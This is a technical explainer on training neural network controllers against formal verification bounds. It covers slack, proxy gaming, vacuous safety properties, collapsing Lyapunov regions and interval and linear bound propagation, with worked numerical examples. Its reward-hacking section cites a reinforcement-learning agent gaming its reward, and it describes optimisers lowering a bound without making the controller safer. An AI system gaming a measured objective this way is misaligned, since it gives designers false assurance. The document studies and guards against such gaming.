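# Training neural controllers on formal verification bounds, and how the objective can be gamed

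## Neural controllers, verified bounds and proxies

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as position and speed, and returns an action, such as a motor command. Neural networks can represent control laws that older design methods cannot produce, since many of those methods handle only linear or polynomial controllers. However, neural controllers come with no guarantee of good behaviour, and simulations and test flights cannot provide one because they cover only a finite number of situations. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that the controller meets a safety requirement in every state of a given region.

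Engineers have usually run the verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, after training. Certified training runs it during training. The verifier computes a bound, a number that the worst possible violation of the requirement provably cannot exceed, and gradient descent changes the network's weights to lower the bound. If the bound reaches zero, no violation is left. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and by 2021 they were extending it to control. *Failing with Grace* (2021) describes retraining a robot's controller with a penalty on the overlap between the unsafe states and a computed region that contains every state the robot could reach. In *Verification in the Loop* (2021), a verifier also computes the current controller's reachable states as part of learning.

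During training, the bound is a proxy for safety, and an optimiser can often improve a proxy without improving what it represents. This proxy is unusual because it is backed by a proof, and whether the optimiser can game it depends largely on exactly what the proof guarantees.

### A drone and an obstacle

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a small network to fly a simulated drone past two obstacles to a goal. The drone's state consists of three position and three velocity values. The network is the controller, which takes the state as input and outputs three accelerations. The plant is the system being controlled, here a set of equations with a little drag and a little coupling between the axes. If f is the plant, π the controller and x the current state, the next state is f(x, π(x)). Applying this formula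 repeatedly to each new state gives the closed loop. Verification covers the whole loop because a network that looks safe on its own can still cause a collision when it controls the plant.

The drone starts in a box (each position coordinate between 0 and 1, each velocity between −0.5 and 0.5) and flies for 20 steps. One obstacle has its centre at (2.5, 1.5, 1.0) and a radius of 0.5. A property is the precise statement to be proved, such as that the drone, from every starting state in the box, is outside this obstacle at each of the 20 steps. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) define a property as a set of inputs together with a set of permitted outputs. A counterexample is an input in the input set whose output is not permitted, here a starting state from which the drone hits the obstacle.

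Training needs a number and not just a yes or no. One natural choice is to subtract from 0.5, the obstacle's radius, the drone's smallest distance from the centre during the flight. A flight that comes no closer than 0.7 scores −0.2. A flight that comes as close as 0.4 scores 0.1, since the drone has gone a tenth of a unit inside. The true worst-case violation, v, is the largest score over all starting states in the box, and the property holds exactly when v is zero or less. (Boetius and colleagues use the opposite sign, with positive values for satisfaction, and both conventions are common.)

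Nobody can compute v by trying every starting state, because there are infinitely many. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes the usual sequence. A falsifier first looks for a counterexample by following gradients towards worse states. If it finds one, the property is false and the program stops. Otherwise, the program computes a bound over the whole region in one quick pass. If that bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, the program splits the region into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter, and repeats until it proves the property on every box, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It reports these outcomes as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" respectively.

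A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true or, as *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts it, if no counterexample exists whenever it reports a proof. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. A sound but incomplete verifier never certifies a dangerous drone, but it may fail to certify a safe one. Completeness requires exact verification, which is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The running time of every known algorithm therefore grows very rapidly with network size in the worst case. Boetius and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for tools that are both sound and complete, while Li and colleagues, like most people in the field, also speak of incomplete verifiers.

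### The bound, the violation and the slack

Let b be the certified bound that the verifier computes. Its distance from the true worst-case violation is the slack, s, so that

b = v + s.

This defines s, which is never negative if the verifier is sound. Slack arises because the verifier replaces the nonlinear parts of the calculation with simpler shapes that are guaranteed to enclose them, and these shapes also include impossible flights.

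A search for bad states gives a number on the other side. Let a be the attack value, the worst score that the search turned up. Some actual start produced it, so the true worst case is at least as bad, and the three numbers stand in a fixed order:

a ≤ v ≤ b.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, include both the attack value a and the verified bound b in their training loss. They note that the gradient search used to compute a is not guaranteed to find the true maximum v. An attack value below zero therefore does not prove safety. But since a is at most v, the slack s = b − v is at most b − a.

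Some invented numbers for the drone show what training can and cannot see.

| Controller | True violation v | Slack s | Bound b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| E | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The optimiser has access only to the last column. Controller E's bound b is below zero, and v can never exceed b, so the drone misses the obstacle from every start in the box. This proof holds however much slack the bound has.

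When the bound is above zero, lowering it does not necessarily make the controller safer. From A to B the bound falls by more than half, but the drone flies just as deep into the obstacle because only the slack in the bound has shrunk. From B to C the bound falls again while the worst flight gets worse. B and D have the same bound, yet B hits the obstacle and D clears it comfortably. Lowering the bound does reduce the guaranteed maximum depth (with C, no flight can go deeper than 0.25), but this helps little where any contact is a crash.

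Short of a proof, a falling bound establishes that the worst-case violation v has shrunk only if the new bound is below the old attack value, which is the violation the search found for the old controller. Suppose the old attack value was 0.08 and the new controller has a bound of 0.05. The old worst case was at least 0.08 and the new one is at most 0.05, so v has fallen. A training curve that shows only the bound lacks the attack values needed for this comparison.

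Real controllers show the same separation. Chaudhury and colleagues trained policies to steer a unicycle, a simple wheeled vehicle, past two obstacles. With one policy, every sampled path missed the obstacles, but the verifier's enclosure of the reachable states was so wide that it overlapped one of them, and proving safety required a method that takes more computation. In another experiment, they varied the weight of a loss term that penalises the volume of these enclosures. The enclosures were much tighter with a weight of 4 than with 0.05, but the vehicle drove almost identically in sampled trajectories, which could miss rare bad starting states.

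A proof, and therefore v, covers only the property as written, and the drone's property refers to 20 separate moments. A drone can clip the edge of the obstacle between two of those moments without violating the property. It can also brake and hover in the starting box for the entire flight, because the property does not mention the goal.

### Why train on the bound at all

Training a controller for good behaviour and verifying it afterwards avoids optimising a bound that is easily confused with its slack, but it can produce a controller like D, which is safe and has no proof. Chaudhury and colleagues describe two ways in which late verification fails. If the finished controller violates the property, no sound verifier can prove that the property holds. If the controller satisfies the property, a fast verifier may be too loose to prove it, and a complete verifier may be too slow to finish.

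The main alternative is counterexample-guided training, which searches for individual states where the property fails and trains the network on them. It removes violations well but does not directly reduce the slack in the bounds, so the resulting controller tends to behave well but take hours to verify. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. When the controller could see the full state, verification took 1.1 hours after counterexample-guided training and 49 seconds after training on bounds. When it had to estimate the state from partial measurements, the times were 8.9 hours and 0.8 hours. Training on bounds also produced larger certified regions, 16 times as large in the first case and 164 times as large in the second.

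Part of that saving comes from the subdivision of the state space built up during training, which the verifier received in the faster runs. Without it, the first case took 144 seconds and the second did not finish within the 12-hour limit. Li and colleagues, whose tutorial shares two authors with that paper, report a more modest factor of five for a planar quadrotor. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its size depends a good deal on the set-up.

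Chaudhury and colleagues deliberately penalise loose enclosures because, when the enclosures are tight, a fast verifier can check the controller while it operates. But a fall in the loss that comes from reduced slack is not evidence that the drone has become less likely to crash.

### What counts as gaming a proxy

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has a literature on measured objectives that come apart from real ones. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the phenomenon its first formal definition. (The conference version of the paper has "Reward Gaming" in its title.) Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy, meaning its expected total reward with later rewards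 discounted, under one reward function, and J₂ its expected return under another. The pair is hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy improves the result by one measure and worsens it by the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom alone is safe to optimise, since it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two.

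The main theorem severely limits which proxies can be safe in this sense. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set must be equivalent on it. A reward is non-trivial if it distinguishes at least two of the policies, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. A set is open, roughly, if it includes every small adjustment of each of its policies' action probabilities. The paper's abstract states the result more strongly, as if one of the rewards had to be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent pairs.

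The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a reward amounts to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If a policy can move a little every way in that space, and two rewards point in different directions, some small change to the policy will raise its return under one reward and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the same conclusion holds when the policies are restricted to all those close to optimal, or to all those close to deterministic. It fails for any finite set in which at least two policies differ in those frequencies, because there is then always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

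This theorem does not apply to certified bounds, because it assumes finitely many states and actions, and returns that are averages. A drone's states form a continuum, and v is a maximum over starting states, not a weighted sum. The definition still applies to controllers, where a bound is hackable if switching from one controller to another can lower the bound while raising the true violation. Since b = v + s, this happens exactly when the slack falls by more than the violation rises. In the step from B to C in the table, for example, the slack falls by 0.15 and the violation rises by 0.10. The bound would be unhackable if every controller had the same slack, but there is no reason to expect this, since training on bounds works partly by changing the slack.

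Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the optimiser may never find the bad pair. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a more practical test, which compares the result of optimisation with a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this test less strict than the earlier one. As that paper formulates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a controller, the test would be whether the network earns less true reward after training on the bound than it did before.

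Both definitions require the true objective to get worse, so neither covers the step from A to B, where only the slack changed. Proxy gaming in the wider sense includes that step, because the measured objective improved and the true objective did not.

No score on an ordinary proxy guarantees that the real goal has been met. However many points the boat scored, they would not show that it would finish the race. But a sound bound of zero or less proves that a controller has no violation, however the optimiser found it, so that controller can never be worse than one with a violation. The bound can still rank controllers wrongly. Among those without proofs, it may favour the more dangerous one, and among those with proofs, it may favour the one with the thinner safety margin.

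### The four openings that remain

Until the proof is complete, the bound stays positive and training can lower the loss by reducing the slack s alone. The remedy is to use the loss only as a training signal and run a full verification afterwards to decide whether the property holds. Shi and colleagues rest the soundness of their result on that final verification. At the end of training, up to 6% of their subregions still lacked a proof.

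Getting v to zero or below does not protect against a badly written property. Shi and colleagues train the controller together with a second network that computes an energy-like score. The score must fall at every step, but this condition applies only to states whose score is below a threshold. Training can therefore satisfy the condition by raising the score almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any states covered. The verified result that v is zero or less is then correct, but the proof covers very little. As with the hovering drone, this is vacuous satisfaction, where a property holds because it requires almost nothing. Shi and colleagues add a loss term to keep the covered region large, and call it a necessary component of the training.

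A bug in the verifier can break this relation by making s negative, and a bound below zero is then compatible with a crash. Zhou and colleagues hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which Shi and colleagues use and which won the field's 2026 competition. Even correct code can give a wrong bound, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). These errors are more worrying in training than in ordinary use, because an optimiser can lower the loss by making s negative as well as by making the flight safer.

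The v in the relation also depends on the plant model, because it is the worst case for the model's equations. Shi and colleagues, like most people who work on this problem, assume that the dynamics are known. Chaudhury and colleagues' equations for their drone include a drag coefficient of 0.01 but no term for wind. A controller that barely clears the simulated obstacle gets the same proof as one that clears it by a wide margin, but gusts may push only the first into the obstacle.

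## Writing a safety property that an empty solution cannot meet

A drone that hovers in its starting box for 20 steps passes its safety proof because the property does not require it to go anywhere. A better verifier would not help, since the proof is correct. Engineers have to find such gaps when they write the property, because gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the resulting behavior is what they intended. Four kinds of property are common in work on neural controllers, and each has its own empty solution.

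### Avoiding obstacles for K steps

The simplest kind uses a set X of starting states, a set U of unsafe states and a number of steps K, the horizon:

for every x₀ in X and every t from 1 to K, xₜ is not in U.

The drone's property has this form, with K = 20. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses the same form for five simulated tasks, two with road vehicles and three with quadrotors. In one, a car has to follow its lane at a target speed. The proof covers upper limits on the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its angle to the lane and its speed. There is no minimum speed, so a car that stops in its lane satisfies the property for any K.

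Wu and colleagues relied on the reward to keep their vehicles moving. Their training loss adds a penalty on the verified bound to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which favours progress on the task. In four of the five tasks, their controllers earned about as much reward as controllers from five established safe-learning methods, which would be unlikely if the vehicles were standing still. In lane following, the fifth task, they earned 214, against 326 to 383 for the other methods. A car driven more slowly or cautiously would produce such a drop, but it could also have other causes. The proof cannot show whether the car was driven this way, because it would be equally valid for a parked car.

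A second gap is that the proofs cover only part of each 500-step episode: 80 steps in lane following, 50 in three other tasks and 15 in three-dimensional flight. A quadrotor that drifts slowly towards a wall and hits it at step 51 still satisfies a 50-step property.

A controller that stays safe up to the horizon can still fail later. Wu and colleagues tested controllers on 10 million sampled starting states. With MBPPO, a comparison method, a planar quadrotor avoided fixed obstacles for 50 steps from at least 99.9% of the starting states, but for all 500 steps from only 84.5%. The controllers trained on bounds had no failures in 500 steps, but beyond step K the only evidence of their safety comes from these sampled tests.

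Engineers can close this gap by also requiring every state reachable at step K to be back in X. The same proof then covers the next K steps, and so on indefinitely. A drone that flies to a goal will not return to its starting box, so its final states must lie in some other safe set that it provably never leaves.

A reach-avoid property adds a goal set G. From every starting state, the system has to enter G within K steps and stay outside U until it does. Hovering no longer satisfies the property, unless the goal overlaps the starting box. But the property doesn't restrict the system after it reaches G, so a drone that crosses the goal at full speed and hits the wall behind it still satisfies the property. In Wu and colleagues' quadrotor tasks, the goal appears only in the reward, and the proofs cover only avoidance.

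### Staying in a safe set for ever

A set of states is forward invariant if every state in it leads to a next state that is also in it. If the set contains no unsafe states, proving this for a single step guarantees safety for all time, and the verifier does not have to follow long trajectories, over which its bounds become looser. Wu and colleagues concede that verifying over a finite horizon, as they do, gives a clearly weaker guarantee, but they chose it because forward invariance has proved extremely hard to achieve for all but the simplest dynamics.

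Invariance does not require progress either. A single state where the drone can hover is an invariant set, and so, trivially, is the empty set. The property "the controller has some safe invariant set" is therefore almost worthless unless it also specifies which states the set must contain.

### The Lyapunov condition

Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, combines invariance with progress towards a target. It uses a function V, the energy-like score from the previous section. Let e be the equilibrium, the target state in which the system stays once it is there. V is zero at e and positive everywhere else, which Shi and colleagues guarantee through the formula for V, so that the verifier need not prove it. The verifier has to prove that, for every state xₜ in a box B,

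if V(xₜ) < ρ, then V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ is in B.

The box B is the region of interest and contains e. The states in B where V is below the threshold ρ form the set S, the certified part of the region of attraction. The constant κ sets the minimum rate at which V falls. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% at each step, so less than 1% of its original value is left after 50 steps. The final clause requires the next state to stay in B, because the proof doesn't cover states outside it.

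S is therefore forward invariant. From any state in S, the next state has a smaller V, so it is still below the threshold, and still in B. The same argument applies at every later step. V shrinks towards zero, so the system approaches e, the only state where V is zero. A drone that hovers anywhere else breaks the condition because its V does not fall.

The condition covers only convergence, so if there is an obstacle inside S, the drone may fly through it on its way to the target. The proof may also leave out a small region around the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a small set around the equilibrium, where small violations are unavoidable because the learned V is not exactly zero at e. It proves that every trajectory from the certified region enters this set and stays there. For a planar quadrotor,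 it proves only that V decreases in the very thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. No trajectory can cross the shell outwards, so the set inside it is invariant, but the proof does not establish that the quadrotor settles at its target.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the formulation that Shi and colleagues use, including the threshold ρ. Earlier researchers required V to fall at every state in the box B, then certified the largest set of low-V states that did not touch the box's edge. Yang and colleagues objected that this constrains V even at states from which the system may leave the box, and that it certifies too small a set.

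Their example is a point in a plane that moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step. V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is a square centred there. Every state in the square converges to the origin without leaving the square, but the older method certifies only the largest circle that fits inside, which covers about 79% of the square's area. The new formulation certifies the whole square.

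The added freedom also lets training remove a violation without making V fall. The older rule treated every state in B where V failed to fall as a violation, but the new one does so only if V is below ρ there, and training can change V.

### How training can empty the region

Shi and colleagues train the controller and V together. The violation that they try to reduce at each state is

g(xₜ) = min{ρ − V(xₜ), D + E}.

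Here D is the amount by which V(xₜ₊₁) exceeds (1 − κ)V(xₜ), and E measures how far the next state lies outside the box. Both are zero if there is no excess. Because g is the smaller of two entries, it is zero or less whenever either entry is. Training can therefore repair a failing state either by changing the controller so that V falls, or by raising V at that state to ρ, which removes the state from S.

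The second way can be easy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let ρ be 1 and κ be 0.1, and suppose that V is 0.95 at the current state and 0.98 at the next, which is still in the box. Then D is 0.98 − 0.855 = 0.125 and ρ − V is 0.05, so g, the smaller of the two, is 0.05. The gradient of g therefore acts on ρ − V, and raising V at the current state from 0.95 to 1 removes the violation, although the controller still sends the system the wrong way. Failing states near the edge of S are the easiest to remove this way, and removing them leaves other states at the edge.

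Training can also shrink the whole region without changing the controller. If V becomes 100 times larger everywhere, the required fall in V holds at the same states, because both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor. But S now contains only the states where the old V was below ρ/100. Shi and colleagues use a quadratic V for their larger systems, so the region becomes ten times narrower in every direction, and in six dimensions its volume falls by a factor of a million.

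Shi and colleagues warn of this collapse. The region cannot disappear completely, because V is zero at e and so a small neighbourhood of e always stays below the threshold. The controller still has to work inside the region, but bringing a quadrotor to rest when it is already almost at rest is much easier than the task its designers had in mind.

Training cannot shrink the starting set X of an avoid property, because X is fixed beforehand. However, an avoid property requires too little of the controller. The Lyapunov condition is stricter, but it applies only in a region that the trained networks determine, so training can shrink that region.

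*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024), the first version of Shi and colleagues' paper, describes another shortcut. A controller could send the system out of the box to a state where V happens to be small, so that V appears to have fallen. To prevent this, the method treats V as at least slightly above ρ for every state outside the box when computing the bound on V's decrease.

### Keeping the region large

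To compute the loss term that prevents this collapse, Shi and colleagues draw random states from the box at each training step and measure the proportion with V below ρ. If that proportion is below a target, the term penalises states where V exceeds a value just under ρ, in proportion to the excess. This lowers V and brings more states into S. Once the proportion reaches the target, the term is zero.

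The printed formula for this term is probably a misprint, so anyone who reimplements the term should follow this description instead. The formula contains V + ρ − ε, where ε is a small margin, but the description calls for V − ρ + ε. As printed, the term would also penalise states well inside the region. The same signs appear in the 2024 version and in the one Shi and colleagues published in June 2026.

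There are other ways to keep the region from collapsing. Yang and colleagues define their whole problem as maximising the volume of S, and during training they push S to include selected states that a classical linear controller suggests should belong to it. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, tie V to a function from a theorem by Zubov, which rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the exact edge of the true region of attraction. The function's value at a state depends on how far the system strays from the target, and for how long, as it returns. This gives V a fixed scale, so making it 100 times larger would increase the loss. Li and colleagues also warn that training only on states outside the current region risks collapsing it towards the equilibrium, while training only on states inside it gives no signal to enlarge it.

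### How much of the box was certified

Shi and colleagues report the volume of each certified region and the dimensions of each box, so the certified share of a box is the region's volume divided by the box's volume. The box for the pendulum, for example, runs from −12 to 12 in both dimensions, so its area is 24 × 24 = 576. The certified area with large torque is 505.4, or 88% of the box. The table's last column gives the side of a smaller box with the certified volume, as a percentage of the original side.

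| System | Dimensions | Volume of box | Certified volume | Share | Equivalent side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 576 | 505.4 | 88% | 94% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 576 | 457.9 | 79% | 89% |
| Pendulum, partial measurements | 4 | 23.4 | 12.23 | 52% | 85% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 36 | 20.79 | 58% | 76% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 36 | 14.03 | 39% | 62% |
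| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 1.35 | 8.4% | 54% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 5,429 | 46.95 | 0.86% | 45% |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 5,429 | 54.39 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Planar quadrotor, partial measurements | 8 | 0.0010 | 0.0000011 | 0.11% | 43% |

The certified volumes are themselves estimates, since Shi and colleagues counted the points of a grid that fell inside each region.

The 0.11% share is a misleading measure of the region's size, because in eight dimensions volume falls much faster than width. A box with sides 80% as long as the original would hold only 17% of its volume, and a box with the certified volume would have sides about 43% as long. The region's shape also limits its share. A quadratic V gives an ellipsoidal region, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. An ellipsoid with the same proportions as that one and the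 certified volume would be about 72% as wide. Similarly, the 164-fold gain in volume over the earlier controller corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide. These widths are averages over all directions, and the real region could be long in some and thin in others.

The loss term did not enforce its targets. Shi and colleagues set the target proportion between 60% and 90% for the pendulum and path tracking and at 10% for the other systems, and raised it as high as they could while still training successfully. Path tracking with small torque ended at 39%, and the cart-pole, the aircraft and both quadrotors ended below 10%. The term competes with the rest of the loss, and a larger region is harder to verify. The term evidently kept the region from vanishing, but anyone who needs a region of a particular size has to check for it after training.

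The share also depends on the size of the box, which the engineers choose. For the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, Shi and colleagues certified 8.4% of a box with a volume of 16. Li and colleagues certified less than 1% of their final training box, but their region had an average volume of 306, about 19 times that of Shi and colleagues' entire box. The comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues model the system in continuous time and Shi and colleagues in discrete steps. Since a small region can fill most of a small box, the share means little unless the volume is reported with it.

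Volume also doesn't show whether the region contains the right states. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in image classification, described in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Researchers usually verify a classifier in a small neighbourhood around each reference image. When the references were the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the proofs were valid and covered infinitely many images, but none of the unseen test images. A verified neighbourhood has to stop before it reaches a misclassified image, and the nearest misclassified image is typically closer to a training image than a new image is. A quadrotor's region could in principle fail in the same way if it left out the tilts and speeds that gusts of wind produce.

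### Vacuity checks from formal methods

Engineers who verify hardware and software ran into this problem decades ago. They use model checkers, programs that decide whether a system satisfies a property about its behaviour over time. A typical property is that if a request is sent, it is eventually acknowledged. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) points out that any system that never sends a request satisfies this property. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994, because the "if" part of the property is never true.

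*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, summarises the later research. In 2001 Beer and colleagues published an efficient method for detecting such empty passes. In 2003 Kupferman and Vardi gave a more general definition, under which a formula is vacuous if it holds and one of its parts has no effect on the result. Vacuity checks have since become standard in commercial model checkers.

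The definition suggests a simple test, which is to replace "receives an acknowledgement" with something impossible and run the model checker again. If the property still holds, the system never sends a request, and the original pass was empty.

However, this test does not detect the collapse when applied to the Lyapunov condition. With an impossible conclusion, the condition holds only if V is at least ρ everywhere in the box, which is never true because V is zero at the equilibrium. A tiny region would therefore pass as non-vacuous. For a learned region, the check has to measure coverage, meaning how many states satisfy the "if" part and which ones.

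The test also misses the hovering drone, because its property applies to every state in the starting box and each part of the property affects the result. The property lacks a requirement that no analysis of the formula can supply, but trying a deliberately useless controller can reveal the gap.

### Checks to make before training

1. Mark every part of the property that depends on a network in training. In the Lyapunov condition this is V, and through V the region S. Set a minimum size for S in advance and make it a condition for accepting the controller, since a loss term only encourages it.

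2. List the states that the controller has to handle. For a drone, this could be a smaller box C of positions, tilts and speeds from which it has to recover. Then add a second property, that V(x) < ρ for every x in C. A verifier can check this in the same way as the main condition, and a region that has collapsed will fail.

3. Run useless controllers against the property, such as one that always outputs zero and one that brakes and holds its position. If either satisfies it, add a goal with a deadline or a minimum speed.

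4. Make V 100 times larger, leave the controller alone and recompute the full loss. If the loss falls, the term that protects the region is too weak.

5. Decide what should happen after step K. Either require the states at step K to lie in a safe set that the system provably never leaves, or state the horizon next to the result and simulate well beyond it.

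## Computing an output bound that training can use

Training recomputes the certified bound every time the controller's weights change, so the calculation has to be fast. It also has to provide the bound's gradient with respect to the weights. Fast calculations give somewhat loose bounds on the controller's output. The looseness varies between controllers, so the choice of calculation affects which controller training produces.

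A constructed example of a controller with a single adjustable weight illustrates this with numbers small enough to check by hand. The controller's true worst case is known exactly.

### A controller with one weight

The plant is a point on a line. Its position x starts somewhere between −1 and 1, and one step of control moves it to

x′ = x + u.

The property is that |x′| ≤ 1 for every starting position, so the point never leaves the interval. The controller is a small network with two ReLU units and a weight a between 0 and 1:

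u = −a·ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(−x).

Only the first unit is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. Each pushes the point back towards zero with u = −ax, so x′ = (1 − a)x and the true worst case of |x′| is 1 − a. The controller does nothing at a = 0 and brings every position to zero in one step at a = 1, so a = 1 is the best choice. The property holds for every a in the range, by a margin that increases with a.

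### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe it by the centre μ and the radius r of each range. A linear layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant c turns these into

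new centre = Wμ + c, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, is even easier, because applying it to the two ends of the old range gives the two ends of the new one.

In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. The controller multiplies the first by −a and the second by a, which puts u in [−a, a]. Adding x puts x′ in [−(1 + a), 1 + a]. The interval bound on |x′| is therefore 1 + a, while the true worst case is 1 − a.

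x′ could reach 1 + a only if x were 1 and ReLU(−x) were also 1, but the second condition requires x to be −1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that x and u depend on the same position. This is especially harmful in control, because a feedback controller works by opposing the state it measures. Without the link between state and action, the calculation treats the controller's correction as a disturbance of size a that could push in either direction, so a stronger correction produces a worse bound.

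The result also depends on how the calculation is arranged. If x − ax were first simplified to (1 − a)x, intervals would give exactly 1 − a. Gowal and colleagues use a limited form of this simplification by merging a network's last linear layer with the linear expression for the property, which removes the slack that the layer would have added. There is less opportunity to do this in a closed loop, because a nonlinear plant often comes between the network's output and the property.

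Intervals are attractive because they take only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues report that each pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with interval bounds. It took 8.5 seconds when training on the worst examples that a search could find, and 2 minutes with an earlier certified method that used more elaborate bounds.

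### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, the method behind the α,β-CROWN verifier, tracks how a network's output depends on its input, information that interval bounds discard. In three stages, it bounds the output between two linear functions of the input (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*).

First, the method finds a range for the number y that enters each ReLU. If the range contains no negative numbers, ReLU(y) is simply y, and if it contains no positive numbers, ReLU(y) is 0. In both cases there is no approximation. If the range runs from −p to q, with both p and q positive, the unit is undecided. The method then encloses it between two lines:

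αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ q(y + p)/(q + p).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Second, the method works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. After each layer, it collects the terms and repeats the process until only the input variables remain.

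Third, the method finds the largest value of the resulting linear function over the box. This needs no search, because a linear function on a box is largest at a corner.

In the example both units are undecided, with p = q = 1, so the upper line is (y + 1)/2. To bound x′ from above, the first unit gets its lower line, αx, and the second gets its upper line, (1 − x)/2:

x′ ≤ x − aαx + a(1 − x)/2 = (1 − a/2 − aα)x + a/2.

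Over the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most |1 − a/2 − aα| + a/2. The best slope α minimizes the first term. Up to a = 2/3, that slope is α = 1, and the bound is 1 − a, with no slack. From a = 2/3 to a = 1, the slope α = 1/a − 1/2 makes the first term zero, so the bound is a/2. The lower bound on x′ is the negative of the upper bound, so the same values bound |x′|.

The linear bound is tighter than the interval bound because it keeps x as a variable until the last stage, where the controller's −aαx can cancel part of it. At a = 0.5 the linear bound is 0.5 and the interval bound is 1.5. The linear bound is still loose for stronger controllers. At x = 0 the upper line for the second unit has a height of 1/2, although the unit outputs 0 there, so the bound can never be below a/2, whatever the slope of the lower line.

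Fast-Lin, a method that preceded CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues choose a slope of 1 when q is at least p and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On image classifiers, this increased certified distances by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin. A certified distance is the amount by which an image can provably change without changing its label.

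However, area is not a reliable guide to choosing the slope. In the example, every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area, yet a slope of 0 gives a bound of 1 for every controller and a slope of 1/2 gives 1 − a/2. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls all these lower lines tightest lines. None of them lies above another over the whole range, so none is better in every case. The same paper reports that tighter lines inside a network can sometimes produce a looser bound on its output. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to improve the final bound, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial. The "best slope" in the example comes from such an adjustment.

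Plants and Lyapunov conditions contain operations other than ReLU, and CROWN can handle any operation that has a linear function below it and another above it. For the sine of an angle, these are tangents to the curve or lines that join two of its points. For a product xy in which both factors lie in [−1, 1], one lower bound follows from the fact that (x + 1)(y + 1) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

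xy ≥ −x − y − 1.

Such rules let the verifier treat the controller, the plant and the function V as one calculation and carry linear bounds through all of it.

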